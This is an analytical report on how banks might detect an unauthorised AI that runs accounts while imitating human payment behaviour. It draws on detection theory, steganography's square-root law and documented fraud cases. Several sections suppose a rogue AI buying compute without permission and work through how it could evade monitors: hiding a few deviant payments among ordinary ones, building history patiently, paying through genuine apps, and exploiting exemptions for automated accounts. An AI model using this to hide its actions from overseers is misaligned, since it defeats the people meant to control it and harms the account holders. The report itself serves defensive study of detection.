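*Total variation distance* (TV) measures how much two probability distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a person makes 2% of their payments between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., while a script that runs around the clock makes 33% of its payments then. A detector that flags every night payment flags 33% of the script's payments and 2% of the person's, a gap of 31 percentage points. No other rule based only on whether a payment was made at night has a larger gap, so TV is 0.31.

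In general, TV is the largest gap that any rule can achieve. With P for the machine's distribution, Q for the human one and A for any set of outcomes that a detector might flag:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For any detector, the gap is its true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR), so

TPR − FPR ≤ TV

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine transaction patterns is 0.10 and a bank accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of machines. This limit applies to every possible detection rule, so more computing power or a cleverer design wouldn't raise it.

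Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a matching limit for the AUC:

AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

A TV of 0.10 therefore limits the AUC to at most 0.595, which is close to guessing. The paper is about text and predicts that better language models will shrink TV and make detection harder, but the formula holds for any two distributions, including patterns of payments or keystrokes.

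Real detectors usually do worse than these limits. The best possible detector achieves a gap equal to TV at one threshold, which may be far too lenient for a bank.

### How evidence builds up

Small differences add up when an investigator can examine many actions from the same account. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made this point in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, in reply to the pessimistic reading of the AUC limit. In their example, an investigator collects many posts from a social media account before deciding whether a bot wrote them.

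*Relative entropy*, or KL (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it), is a convenient measure of how the evidence accumulates:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

KL is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If actions are independent, the KL of n actions is n times the KL of one. A standard inequality then limits TV for the whole record:

TV ≤ √(n·KL/2)

Suppose the script has learned to nearly match human hours, making 2.7% of its payments at night compared with the person's 2%. TV for a single payment is only 0.007, and KL is about 0.001. The table shows the limit this KL places on detection as payments accumulate.

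| Actions observed | TV at most | AUC at most | Machines caught at a 1% false positive rate, at most | Rough estimate for the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 11% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 33% | 5% |
| 2,000 | No limit | No limit | No limit | 37% |
| 20,000 | No limit | No limit | No limit | Nearly 100% |

At 2,000 actions the formula gives 1, which TV can never exceed anyway, so the imitator has no guaranteed protection. But detection isn't certain either. Out of 2,000 payments, the person would make about 40 at night and the script about 54. The person's count typically varies by about six in either direction, so 54 would be suspicious but not conclusive. The last column assumes that the detector knows both patterns exactly and that its scores follow bell curves of equal width.

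An account that makes two payments a day takes ten days to reach 20 payments and nearly three years to reach 2,000. Better imitation lengthens the wait. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the number of observations needed for a given AUC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so halving that distance requires about four times as many observations. They concluded that detection is nearly always possible with enough data unless the distributions are identical. This holds in their model, but a bank may not have enough data until long after the money has gone, and a customer's habits may change in the meantime.

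A KL of 0.001 per action would also be very good imitation by the standards of recent tests. In Lotto and colleagues' study of artificial typing, detectors trained on the same method that produced the typing reached an AUC above 0.9 with 70 keystrokes. If the scores follow a bell curve and the keystrokes are independent, that corresponds to a KL of at least 0.023 per keystroke, more than 20 times as much. A login and a payment form can easily supply 70 keystrokes, so a bank may learn more from the typing in one session than from months of payments.

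The calculation so far treats actions as independent, but payments are not. Suppose a program chose each gap between payments at random from a real person's past gaps. Its gaps would have the same distribution as the person's, so comparing them one at a time would give a KL of zero. But the program would not reproduce the long runs of activity found in human records, because those depend on the order of the gaps. For dependent data, the KL must be calculated over the whole sequence, and it can be much larger than a comparison of single actions suggests.

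### Hiding among ordinary actions

An automated actor might not need to imitate a person all the time. Most of an account's payments could be ordinary, with only a few serving the machine's own purpose. *Steganography*, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous such as a photograph, deals with much the same problem and has a well-developed theory.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the watcher's task as a statistical test to tell innocent objects from objects with a hidden message. He measured security by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. If the divergence is zero, the system is perfectly secure. If it is at most ε, the total variation distance (TV) is at most √(ε/2), so an ε of 0.02 keeps TV at or below 0.10. This definition of "indistinguishable" is demanding because it covers every test a watcher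 could run, including those not yet invented.

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) explains that, in theory, a hider who knows the exact distribution of innocent objects can match it and achieve perfect security, while hiding an amount of data proportional to the space available. Ker doubts that anyone knows the distribution of real photographs that well, and asks how we could tell that a real system was perfect. The same doubt applies to human behaviour, because nobody has an exact formula for it.

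Imperfect hiding follows the *square-root law*, under which the amount that can be hidden safely grows only with the square root of the space. The reason is visible in the formulas above. If m out of n actions deviate from the normal pattern, the distribution of a typical action shifts in proportion to m/n. For small shifts, KL grows with the square of the shift, so each action contributes about (m/n)² times a constant. Adding up n actions gives a total proportional to

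n · (m/n)² = m²/n

This total stays the same only if m grows in proportion to √n. About 100 deviant actions might go undetected among 10,000 ordinary ones, and about 1,000 among a million. The share that might go undetected therefore falls from 1% to 0.1% as the record gets longer. These figures omit a constant factor, which depends on how unusual each deviant action is.

Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion*, studied a case that resembles extra payments on an account. Someone secretly adds packets of data to a network connection, and a watcher who can't tell who sent each packet looks for oddities in their timing. When the ordinary packets arrive as a Poisson process and the extra ones do too, their calculation implies

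TV ≤ m / (2√n)

where n is the expected number of ordinary packets and m the expected number of extra ones. Four extra packets among 400 keep TV at or below 0.10, and so do 40 among 40,000. With 40 among 400, the formula guarantees nothing. The extra packets here are unusual only in being extra. Payments that also went to strange recipients would be easier to spot, so fewer of them could hide.

Soltani and colleagues found that about √n packets could still be added to streams that are not Poisson processes, but their method held back some of the ordinary packets. Software that shares an account with its owner would have trouble delaying ordinary payments in the same way, because the owner would notice if one, such as the rent, was late.

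The law holds reasonably well outside simple models. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved a version for data in which each item depends on the one before. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues tested three real methods of hiding messages in digital images against four detectors, and the results closely followed the law.

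Spreading activity over many accounts helps less than one might expect. Ker found in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* that when a watcher combines the evidence from many objects, the total that can be hidden grows only with the square root of their number. By analogy, a machine with 100 similar accounts could hide about ten times as much as a machine with one. This assumes somebody can examine all 100 together, but a bank usually sees only its own accounts and may not know which of them belong together.

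### When the watcher is unsure what is normal

The square-root law usually assumes that the watcher knows exactly what normal activity looks like. Banks don't know this, because a customer's spending rises before Christmas, falls after a job loss and changes a lot when a baby arrives.

Soltani and colleagues expected that if the normal rate varied and the watcher struggled to estimate it, the number of hidden packets could grow in proportion to n instead of √n, but they left the proof to future work. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker found a parallel to the square-root law for a detector with imperfect knowledge. Which of these is closer to banking presumably depends on whether a bank's picture of a customer keeps improving as records accumulate or the customer changes too fast for that.

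A bank can reduce its uncertainty by accounting for whatever it can predict. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyses a watcher who subtracts all predictable radio traffic and tests what is left. The amount that can be hidden still grows with the square root of the number of transmissions, but it is also proportional to the variance of the remaining noise. In a bank account, the predictable part is rent, salary and subscriptions. An AI could therefore hide less in the account of a customer with regular habits than in that of a freelancer with irregular income and frequent travel.

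Ahmadi and colleagues assumed that the watcher knows the size of the remaining noise, and they explicitly excluded lasting uncertainty about it. A bank can therefore use the law as a guide to how the difficulty changes with the length of a record, but not to work out how many suspicious payments an account might contain.

### What favours the imitator

A machine needs examples of human behaviour to imitate it. The 2024 competition showed that examples of typing are plentiful, but payment histories are scarcer, except on public blockchains. A machine could therefore probably learn to imitate human typing more easily than human spending.

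An AI is also harder to detect because a typical account makes few payments. Most of the figures in the table that favour detection are based on thousands of actions, and a new account has none. Detection is harder still if the bank has to keep false positives low. With 200 actions and a KL of 0.001, the best detector at its most favourable threshold would flag a share of machines about 25 percentage points higher than the share of people. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would catch only about 5% of the machines.

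Differences between people also make a machine harder to detect, regardless of how good the machine is. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that earlier theory compared one machine distribution with one human distribution. But a university that checks an essay doesn't know how that student normally writes, so it has to allow for every style a student might have.

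Garland's result also applies to a bank that knows nothing about a customer's habits. Suppose the bank promises that no customer will have more than a 1% chance of being falsely flagged. If the machine's behaviour is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of even one real customer's, a detector can catch it at most 1% + 5% = 6% of the time. The machine could behave unlike most people and still resemble a night-shift worker or an insomniac.

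A promise to every individual is stricter than most banks would make, so Garland also considered the average. Suppose 10% of customers are within a TV of 0.05 of the machine, and a detector catches 80% of machines. It must then flag, on average, at least

0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5%

of all customers. Garland chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody seems to have measured the overlap for payments. If only 0.1% of customers resembled the machine, the minimum would be 0.075%, which a bank could easily accept. The argument shows how variety limits detection, but how much it does so in practice is an open question.

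### The parrot problem

The strongest evidence that imitation fails comes from research on computer networks. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) examined tools that help people get around internet censorship by disguising forbidden traffic as something a government would hesitate to block, such as a Skype video call.

Two of them, SkypeMorph and StegoTorus, reproduced the sizes and timing of Skype's data packets well enough to pass statistical checks of both. But a real Skype call also opens a second connection for control messages, which both tools left out. SkypeMorph passed three of seven simple checks, and StegoTorus passed one. Someone controlling a single Wi-Fi access point could have recognised the traffic, even though the tools were designed to withstand sophisticated statistical analysis.

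Adding the missing control connection would not have been enough to disguise the imitation. When Houmansadr and colleagues dropped a few packets from a real call, activity on the control connection jumped, presumably because Skype was adjusting to a worse network. A fake control connection would show no such jump. Closing the control connection also ended a real call immediately, but it would have no effect on an imitation.

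They concluded that imitation of this kind is fundamentally flawed, because the imitator has to get everything right at once, while the watcher needs to find only a few discrepancies. They also found that a partial disguise can be worse than none, since the disguised traffic was easier to recognise than the ordinary traffic of Tor, the anonymity network whose users the tools were supposed to protect.

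Someone imitating a customer's payments also has to match all the signals jointly. Suppose a customer makes half of their payments in the daytime on a laptop and the other half in the evening on a phone. An imitator matches both shares but chooses the time and the device independently. The TV is then zero for each signal alone but 0.5 for the two together, because half of the imitator's payments are daytime phone payments or evening laptop payments, which the customer never makes.

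A real account has many more such connections. Someone who flies to Spain buys the ticket first, stops visiting their usual supermarket, logs in from a Spanish network and pays in Spanish cafés. These signals are consistent because one trip caused them all. A program that generated each signal separately would have to reproduce the links between them without the trip. The same problem occurs within a session, where agents that replayed real pointer movements still lacked the other mouse signals that accompany them.

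### How far the comparison goes

Customers, however, don't follow a specification. Every copy of Skype follows the same rules, so one missing connection is nearly conclusive evidence of an imitation, but people often break their own patterns. A customer who pays from a laptop one evening for the first time has probably just left their phone in another room. A discrepancy that would be decisive for a censor is therefore often only weak evidence for a bank.

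An automated actor can also use real components instead of imitating them. Houmansadr and colleagues recommended running the genuine program and hiding data inside it. Software that pays through a real banking app automatically has the app's connections and quirks, but it still has to imitate a customer's behaviour.

The comparison also needs adjusting for probing, in which a bank might ask an unexpected question, decline a payment to see what happens, or rearrange a page. The censorship tools failed such tests because they didn't react at all, and a simple script would probably fail too. An AI agent, however, can read the question and answer it. So the bank's best probes are those where the right response depends on something the agent can't access, such as a device it doesn't have or a fact only the customer knows.

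Probing also disrupts real customers. Houmansadr and colleagues suggested closing the control connection only for a small number of calls already under suspicion, because closing it cuts off genuine users. A bank that declined good payments to test its customers would soon lose some of them.

### Human-like or customer-like?

Garland's argument about variety applies when the watcher has no record of the person. A bank usually has one, so it can compare the transactions with that customer's past behaviour instead of asking whether any human might behave this way.

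Behaviour can be *human-like*, meaning within the range of what people do, without being *customer-like*, meaning consistent with the history of one particular account holder. A 3 a.m. transfer to a new recipient is human-like, since somebody makes one every night, but it isn't customer-like if the account belongs to a retired teacher who has paid the same six recipients for years. Garland's proposed remedies for universities include building a profile of each student's writing, which would change the test from whether the writing is human-like to whether it fits that student.

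The second test is harder to pass, partly because one customer provides so few examples. By a standard approximation, someone who estimates a distribution over k categories from N independent observations is left with an average KL of about

(k − 1) / (2N)

For the 24 hours of the day and 500 past payments, this is 23/1,000, or 0.023 per payment. Reducing it to 0.001 would take 11,500 payments, or almost 16 years at two a day. Even a program that had read the customer's entire bank statement could therefore estimate their habits only roughly.

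But the bank also has to estimate the customer's habits from those 500 payments, so it can't detect errors as small as the formula might suggest. Any advantage it has must come from information the imitator lacks, such as years of older records or data on how the customer types and holds the phone. An AI agent running on the customer's device might have much of that information too.

As with typing profiles, the distinction disappears if the AI opened the account or has controlled it from the start. The bank can then check only whether the behaviour is human-like, or whether it fits what the account holder said about their job, income and reasons for opening the account.

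### Payments have to achieve something

A program designed only to look human could copy a real person's payments. But an AI acting without permission presumably needs to buy something, such as computing power, which determines some of the recipients and amounts, however it times the payments.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a customer's payments goes to a new recipient and exceeds $5,000. In 200 payments, the expected number of such payments is 0.2, and the chance of three or more is about one in 900. If an AI needed to make ten of them among those 200, the account would stand out even if every other signal matched the customer's usual behaviour.

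How much this constrains the AI depends on whose account it uses. Large bills for computing power are normal for a software company but strange on a pensioner's account. The AI could hide deviant payments among more ordinary ones, but under the square-root law, hiding twice as many takes about four times as many ordinary payments, which cost money. An operator could try to avoid that expense by paying itself, but the census of x402 payments detected this by tracing where the money went.

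The square-root law offers limited reassurance because it applies to the number of actions, not their dollar value, and one large transfer is a single action. People occasionally buy cars and houses, so a bank can't treat every unusually large payment as proof that a machine is in control. Long-run statistics offer little protection against an AI that needs only one payment, so the bank has to rely on checks when the payment is made.

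### Passing today's detectors

An automated actor may get past every detector a bank owns and still be distinguishable from a person. Total variation distance (TV) measures how well the best possible test could tell the two apart, and a bank runs only a few of the possible tests.

Garland gives a useful formula for what a test result can prove. If a detector classifies equal numbers of machines and people with accuracy a, then

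TV ≥ 2a − 1

The program that labelled Ethereum addresses was right 83% of the time on a nearly even mix of bots and people. If the labels were correct and the sample was representative, the total variation distance between those bots and those people was at least 2 × 0.83 − 1 = 0.66. A detector with an accuracy of 50% gives a minimum of zero, which could mean that the distributions are identical or that the detector is bad. One successful detector therefore proves that an imitation is imperfect, but the imitation may still be imperfect even if every detector tried has failed.

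Nilforushan and colleagues built an agent to test defences. It passed existing detectors, but newly trained ones could still pick up differences between its behaviour and people's.

A bank may have no examples of an unknown AI to train such a detector on, and if the imitation works, the bank won't know which accounts to label as AI-controlled. The imitator also lacks information, because banks keep their tests secret and it may learn only that a payment failed, not which signal caused the failure.

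A bank can store its records and run new tests on old payments, so an account that looks human today may still be exposed as machine-run in a year. That could help an investigator trace the money, but it would come too late to stop the payments.

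## What have fraudsters' attempts at imitation shown?

Criminals have been trying for years to make software look human. Most keep their methods secret, but malware analysts, academics and prosecutors have documented a few attempts in detail.

### Malware that types slowly

ThreatFabric's *New Android Malware Herodotus Mimics Human Behaviour to Evade Detection* (2025), a report by a security company that sells fraud detection, describes malware that lets a criminal operate a victim's phone remotely. Once installed, Herodotus urges the victim to switch on Android's accessibility service, which lets one app read and control others. When the victim opens a banking app, the malware covers it with a fake login screen that collects the password. The criminal can then open the real app and fill in a transfer while the victim sees a message asking them to wait.

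A criminal controlling a phone remotely could type the account number on its keyboard, but a poor connection makes mistakes likely. Many banking trojans therefore enter the whole number at once, which looks automated. The trojan Herodotus has an option called "Delayed text" that enters the characters one at a time, with a random delay of 0.3 to 3 seconds between them. Other malware also pauses, to let slow phones catch up, but those pauses aren't random. ThreatFabric is therefore confident that the delays in Herodotus are meant to look human.

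The delays between keystrokes should defeat a rule that only flags impossibly fast typing. If every delay in the range is equally likely, the average is 1.65 seconds, and a 27-character Italian account number takes about 43 seconds to type. ThreatFabric warns that the delays could even lower the risk estimated by a basic timing check.

A model of the individual customer is harder to fool, because delays can look human without matching that customer's typing. If a customer holds each key for 100 milliseconds and presses the next one 150 milliseconds later, a new character appears every 250 milliseconds. Even the shortest delay in Herodotus is longer than that, and the average is more than six times as long. Some people type this slowly, for example when they copy a number from a paper invoice with one finger. But even they would probably tap two zeros in a row quickly, whereas Herodotus treats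 every pair of characters alike.

ThreatFabric expects newer detectors that model individual users to notice the difference, but it reports no test of any detector against Herodotus. Its analysts found the malware while monitoring places that distribute other malicious apps, and they learned about the delays by reading the code. The developer was advertising Herodotus for rent on an underground forum, and criminals were already using it in Italy and Brazil. The case shows that criminals think timing checks are worth evading, but it doesn't show how often they succeed in evading them.

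### Spam that kept human hours

*Five Incidents, One Theme* describes political spam on Twitter in 2011 and 2012. In five incidents, two related to China and one each to Syria, Russia and Mexico, spammers flooded popular hashtags to drown out the original discussion. The spam followed people's daily rhythm but spiked at fixed minutes of the hour, presumably because whoever scheduled it considered the time of day but overlooked the minute. A check for activity at night would have missed it.

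The spammers' methods varied so much that the researchers found it hard to generalise. But in all five incidents, the spammers had registered accounts in blocks and used automatically generated usernames. Spammers can't change an existing account's registration date the way they can change the timing of future posts.

Echeverria, Besel and Zhou (2017) discovered a later, more elaborately disguised group of more than 350,000 Twitter bots, which posted random quotations from Star Wars novels with a location attached to each post. Real users cluster in towns, but the bots' locations were spread evenly over two rectangles, one covering Europe and the other the United States, so some bots appeared to be tweeting from deserts or the middle of the sea. Herodotus has a similar weakness if its delays are spread evenly between 0.3 and 3 seconds, because the delays, like the bots' locations, would then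 fall within a plausible range but have the wrong distribution.

The operator of the Star Wars bots also created them in batches, and they posted only in the first few minutes after their creation. Echeverria and colleagues used this to find a second network of more than 500,000 bots. A mistake in one set of accounts can therefore help investigators find other sets, provided that other operators make the same mistake.

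### Markets that had to look busy

Cryptocurrency investors often take heavy trading as a sign that other people want a token. CoinMarketCap, a website that publishes prices and trading volumes, bases its list of "trending" tokens partly on volume. This creates demand for *wash trading*, in which one party trades with itself by placing a buy order from one account and a matching sell order from another. The trade adds to the token's volume but only moves money between that party's accounts.

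Gotbit was a *market maker*, a firm that token companies pay to trade in their tokens. Market making is legal, but Gotbit also sold fake volume. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, kept spreadsheets that compared "Created Volume" with "Market Volume". *United States of America v. Aleksei Andriunin* (Gerber, 2024), the FBI affidavit that supported his arrest, describes one that covered about 285 days in 2018 and 2019. It showed 3,384 bitcoin of created volume and 213 of real trading, a ratio of 16 to 1.

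Staff messages show Gotbit trying to make its trading look natural. In February 2022, a client who wanted her token to trend on CoinMarketCap asked for a slow increase in volume. An employee agreed and said it was important for the market to look "organic". In January 2023, the client asked Gotbit to raise daily volume on one exchange from about $160,000 to more than $1.1 million. An employee advised raising it step by step, because CoinMarketCap could detect suspicious activity and stop counting that exchange's volume. Another request was for just enough trading to fill every five-minute interval on the price chart.

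People at other firms allegedly made their trades look like those of many different people. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eighteen Individuals and Entities Charged in International Operation Targeting Widespread Fraud*, prosecutors allege that employees of the market maker ZM Quant described trading ten or twenty times a minute from several wallets so that the activity wouldn't look "fake". The leaders of Saitama, a token company, allegedly coordinated small purchases from many wallets to give the impression of many new buyers.

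The court papers don't include the results of checks by CoinMarketCap or the exchanges, so it is unclear how well the disguise worked against them. But the business lasted from 2018 to 2024, even though Andriunin had explained his wash-trading code in a YouTube interview in 2019. In the last two years of the business, a single Gotbit wallet received more than $42 million.

The cases against the market makers relied on far more than trading patterns. Gerber lists company and exchange records, confidential human sources and undercover agents among the affidavit's sources, and investigators also traced payments on the blockchain. The founder of one client company pleaded guilty and admitted paying Gotbit for fake trading volume. The FBI created its own token, NexFundAI, and had people pose as its promoters. CLS Global was one of the firms that offered to trade the token, and one of its employees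 had told a prospective client that the firm's self-trades were "very hard to track".

Gotbit's trades may have been hard to track on a price chart, but on a public blockchain investigators could quickly show that they went in circles between related parties, according to TRM Labs' *Ten fraudsters from four financial services firms charged*. TRM Labs sells blockchain tracing, so it has an interest in making this sound easy. But the census of x402 payments also found loops of money without relying on payment timing.

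Andriunin pleaded guilty and in June 2025 received eight months in prison. Gotbit had to forfeit about $23 million and stop operating, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation*. The founder of MyTrade, another market maker, pleaded guilty in 2024, and a court sentenced CLS Global in April 2025. The FBI has since repeated the approach, creating several tokens for the investigation described in the IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation*. The defendants in that case include a business development manager at Gotbit.

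### Too many songs

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used bots to play songs he owned on Spotify, Apple Music and other streaming services. The services pay part of their revenue into a pool and divide it by each song's share of all plays, so fake plays take money from other musicians. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith estimated in October 2017 that he had 1,040 accounts and that each could play 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, they would earn about $1.2 million a year.

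Smith needed a huge catalogue because that many plays would have been conspicuous on a handful of songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in 2019. His estimated 661,440 plays a day would average about 66 per song across 10,000 songs, and about three across 200,000. Smith first tried using a music publicist's catalogue and then selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, who later supplied thousands of songs a week.

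Smith also disguised the accounts. He registered them under invented names, paid with debit cards in those names, and used virtual private networks to hide that the accounts were all operating from his home. Between about 2020 and 2023, he put $1.3 million of the proceeds onto the cards.

Smith had made each song look normal, but the accounts still played music like machines. An account that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one every two minutes and 16 seconds if it never stops, and few people listen to music all day and night.

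Several companies noticed something wrong long before his arrest.

| Date | What happened | How Smith's side responded |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | A distributor told him that one song fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse | He denied any plan to commit fraud and asked for the song's release anyway |
| October 2018 | The distributor said several services had reported abuse and that it would remove his music | He denied it. That month, he also told partners they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams" |
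| March 2019 | A streaming service concluded that he had committed fraud | He denied it and demanded his music back. In June he asked for 10,000 more AI songs |
| March and April 2023 | The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which distributes some US streaming royalties, stopped paying him | His representatives denied that he had manipulated plays or used AI to write the songs |

Spreading the plays over many songs created another problem for Smith, because the MLC questioned how he could produce so much music so quickly, as Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* reports. It also didn't lower the total number of plays, which Smith's income depended on. In April 2023, his songs had 81 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music, compared with 9.3 million for Taylor Swift's entire catalogue, according to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever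 music stream fraud case* (2026).

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On October 6, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay back almost $8.1 million. Prosecutors had asked for 46 months, according to MusicRadar's *I betrayed the music community I care so much about*.

### Which lessons hold up?

The best-supported lesson is that imitators change the patterns they think someone is checking. Smith wrote about anti-fraud policies, Gotbit's staff worried about CoinMarketCap, and the developer of Herodotus added a delay with no apparent purpose other than avoiding detection. The patterns they overlooked or left alone stayed machine-like. This evidence may be skewed, because prosecutors quote emails about avoiding detection to help prove intent. Fraudsters who copy a disguise without thinking about it, or who never discuss it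 in writing, are less likely to appear in an indictment.

The cases partly support the common view that signals which are easy to fake fail first. Ticking a checkbox is enough to slow down typing, and Gotbit could raise a token's volume by changing its algorithm's settings. But the minute of the hour is as easy to fake as the hour, and it still exposed the Twitter spammers because they hadn't thought to fake it. An easily faked signal can work for as long as imitators don't know about it, which is a good reason for banks to keep their tests secret.

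The cost of faking a signal can also fall suddenly. A large catalogue of songs used to be reasonable evidence of a real music business, because somebody had to write and record the songs. Smith's supplier charged the greater of $2,000 a month or 15% of the revenue from the songs. Anyone who relies on a signal because it is expensive to fake needs to keep checking that it is still expensive, especially if AI can produce it.

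There is less evidence that detectors respond by moving to signals that are harder to fake. The MLC's question about Smith's output and ThreatFabric's advice to model each customer and look for malware on the phone both fit this idea. But ThreatFabric's advice is a recommendation from a company with something to sell, and streaming services don't publish which signals they used before and after an imitator adapted. Visa's wide view of card testing helps against attackers who spread their attempts thinly, but Visa already had that view.

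The wash traders were mostly caught through informants, undercover agents and money trails, but suspicious streaming first drew attention to Smith, and researchers found the Star Wars bots through their locations. Smith continued for about six years after the first warning because a distributor could remove his music from its own service but couldn't stop him from using another one. A bank that closes a suspicious account would have the same problem if the customer could open one elsewhere.

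### The cases nobody knows about

Somebody detected all of these imitators. An imitator who fooled everyone would not appear in any indictment or research paper, so the known cases make imitation look less effective than it is.

The bias could be large. Suppose there are 80 crude schemes and 20 careful ones, and investigators expose half of the crude ones but only one of the careful ones. Of the 41 known schemes, 40 would be crude. Someone who studied them would conclude that about 98% of imitators are crude, when the true share is 80%, and would have only one example of careful imitation to learn from. Nobody knows the real numbers, because that would require counting the schemes that succeeded.

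Quick failures are also missing from the public record. When a payment firm blocks a clumsy script on its first day, there is usually no trial and no public report. The schemes that end in court tend to have worked for years before they failed. The missing cases probably make informants and undercover agents look more important than they are.

How a case came to light affects what it can prove. The way Smith's songs were streamed attracted suspicion, so his case is evidence that this particular imitation was flawed. ThreatFabric found Herodotus by looking for malware, and might have found it just as easily if its typing had been perfect. The undercover operation against the market makers would also have worked if their trades had been indistinguishable from real ones. These two cases are less biased towards bad imitations, but they also provide less evidence about whether behavioural detection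 works.

### What an AI would do differently

A capable AI could imitate people more cheaply than these fraudsters did. Smith paid people in the United States and abroad to fill in sign-up forms, and Gotbit claimed to have more than 100 team members. AI agents can already do much of this work. They could also behave differently on each account, whereas the fraudsters mostly reused one method across thousands.

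An AI might also be more patient than these fraudsters. Gotbit's employee knew that a sudden jump in volume was risky, but the client wanted results. Smith had to keep his number of plays high because he was paying for thousands of accounts and sharing the proceeds with partners. An AI with no clients or partners could build up an account's history slowly, though it would still be under some pressure if it had to pay for its own computing power.

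An AI's advantage in speed is less certain. Smith took months to change his methods. An AI could rewrite its software in minutes, but only after finding out what had gone wrong. Smith repeatedly demanded proof of the accusations, and one of his representatives complained that the MLC refused to provide any. Smith wanted his royalties, but the proof would also have shown him what to fix next. An AI whose payment failed without explanation would also lack that information.

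The comparison between these fraudsters and an AI is weakest where a scheme failed because of human accomplices. Gotbit had employees who wrote incriminating messages and a client who confessed. It also had to advertise, which let an undercover agent pose as a customer. An AI acting alone would have no service to sell, and no accomplices to inform on it unless it recruited people to open accounts or receive money. It might also need far fewer transactions, because Gotbit was selling fake volume and Smith was earning royalties from it.

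## What happens when most machine-like activity is honest?

A bank that looks for a rogue AI among its customers has to search all its accounts, and nearly all of them are innocent. How likely an alert is to be right therefore depends largely on the *base rate*, which here is the share of accounts that a rogue AI controls.

Suppose a bank has 50 million accounts and an unauthorised AI runs 50 of them. The bank's detector catches 90% of the AI's accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It raises 45 correct alerts and about 50,000 false ones, so only one alert in 1,100 is right. With b for the base rate, the chance that a flagged account really belongs to the AI is

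P(AI | flagged) = b·TPR / (b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR)

Here b is one in a million, TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.001, which gives 0.09%.

A detector that found all 50 of the AI's accounts would add only five correct alerts and still raise the 50,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million, and a test on a few dozen students is too small to show whether a detector meets that standard. Even 0.1% is optimistic. The study of Ethereum addresses had a false positive rate of about 12%, and at that rate the bank would flag six million innocent accounts.

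The alerts still help, because they narrow the search from 50 million accounts to 50,000. If each account takes half an hour to check, 14 analysts could check them all in a year. But the bank couldn't freeze 50,000 accounts to stop 45, so it needs another test before it acts.

### What a second signal adds

A second signal can help a lot if it is independent of the first, meaning that an honest account flagged by one is no more likely than any other honest account to be flagged by the other. Suppose the second signal also catches 90% of the AI's accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, and the bank acts only when both signals flag an account.

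| What triggers an alert | AI accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 45 | About 50,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Both signals, independent | About 41 | 50 | 45% |
| Both signals, overlapping | About 41 | About 10,000 | 1 in 250 |

When the signals are independent, the bank loses about four correct alerts but gets rid of nearly all the false ones. Most of that benefit disappears in the last row, which assumes that 20% of the honest accounts that fail the first test also fail the second, instead of the usual 0.1%.

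Signals from the same behaviour usually overlap. Hour-of-day entropy and the longest daily gap, for example, both mostly measure whether an account is quiet at night, so a couple working opposite shifts could fail both tests. An AI could pass them by making no payments at night.

Signals from different sources should be less likely to flag the same honest accounts. BioCatch claims in *Agentic account takeover* that traces of an agent's software persist however much the agent varies its behaviour. Although this is a vendor's claim, it fits the experiment in which replaying human pointer movements failed to hide the automation software. But a customer's own AI agent may leave the same traces and also pay at machine-like times. As more customers use agents, timing and software traces will increasingly flag the same honest accounts.

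### Regular payments were never rare

People and companies were automating honest transactions long before AI agents existed. Under a *standing order*, a bank sends the same amount to the same recipient on a fixed day, such as $950 for rent on the first of the month. A streaming service charges its subscribers $9.99 every month. A company's cash management software may move everything above a set balance into a savings account each evening, which produces transfers of varying amounts at a regular time. A trading algorithm can send hundreds of orders a minute while the market is open and none after it closes.

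These payments can also produce misleading test results. Suppose a company pays 300 employees on the same day each month, all within a second. Over a year, most of the gaps between its payments are close to zero and 11 are about a month long. The burstiness B is about 0.9, almost the same as for the Wikipedia editor in the earlier example, so a test that treats bursts as human would classify the company as human. Checking the minute of the hour at which the payments are made would reveal a schedule, but only that of an ordinary payroll.

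A bank can exclude many of these payments because it knows where they come from. It runs standing orders itself, and a large employer usually sends its payroll through a channel for businesses. Payments made by outside software, such as a bookkeeping program that a shop owner has connected to the account, are harder to exclude. If 2% of the 50 million accounts used such software and a test for regular timing flagged half of those accounts, they alone would produce 500,000 false alerts, ten times as many as in the original example.

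If the bank exempted every account where it expects automation, it would also exempt an AI that got control of a company's account.

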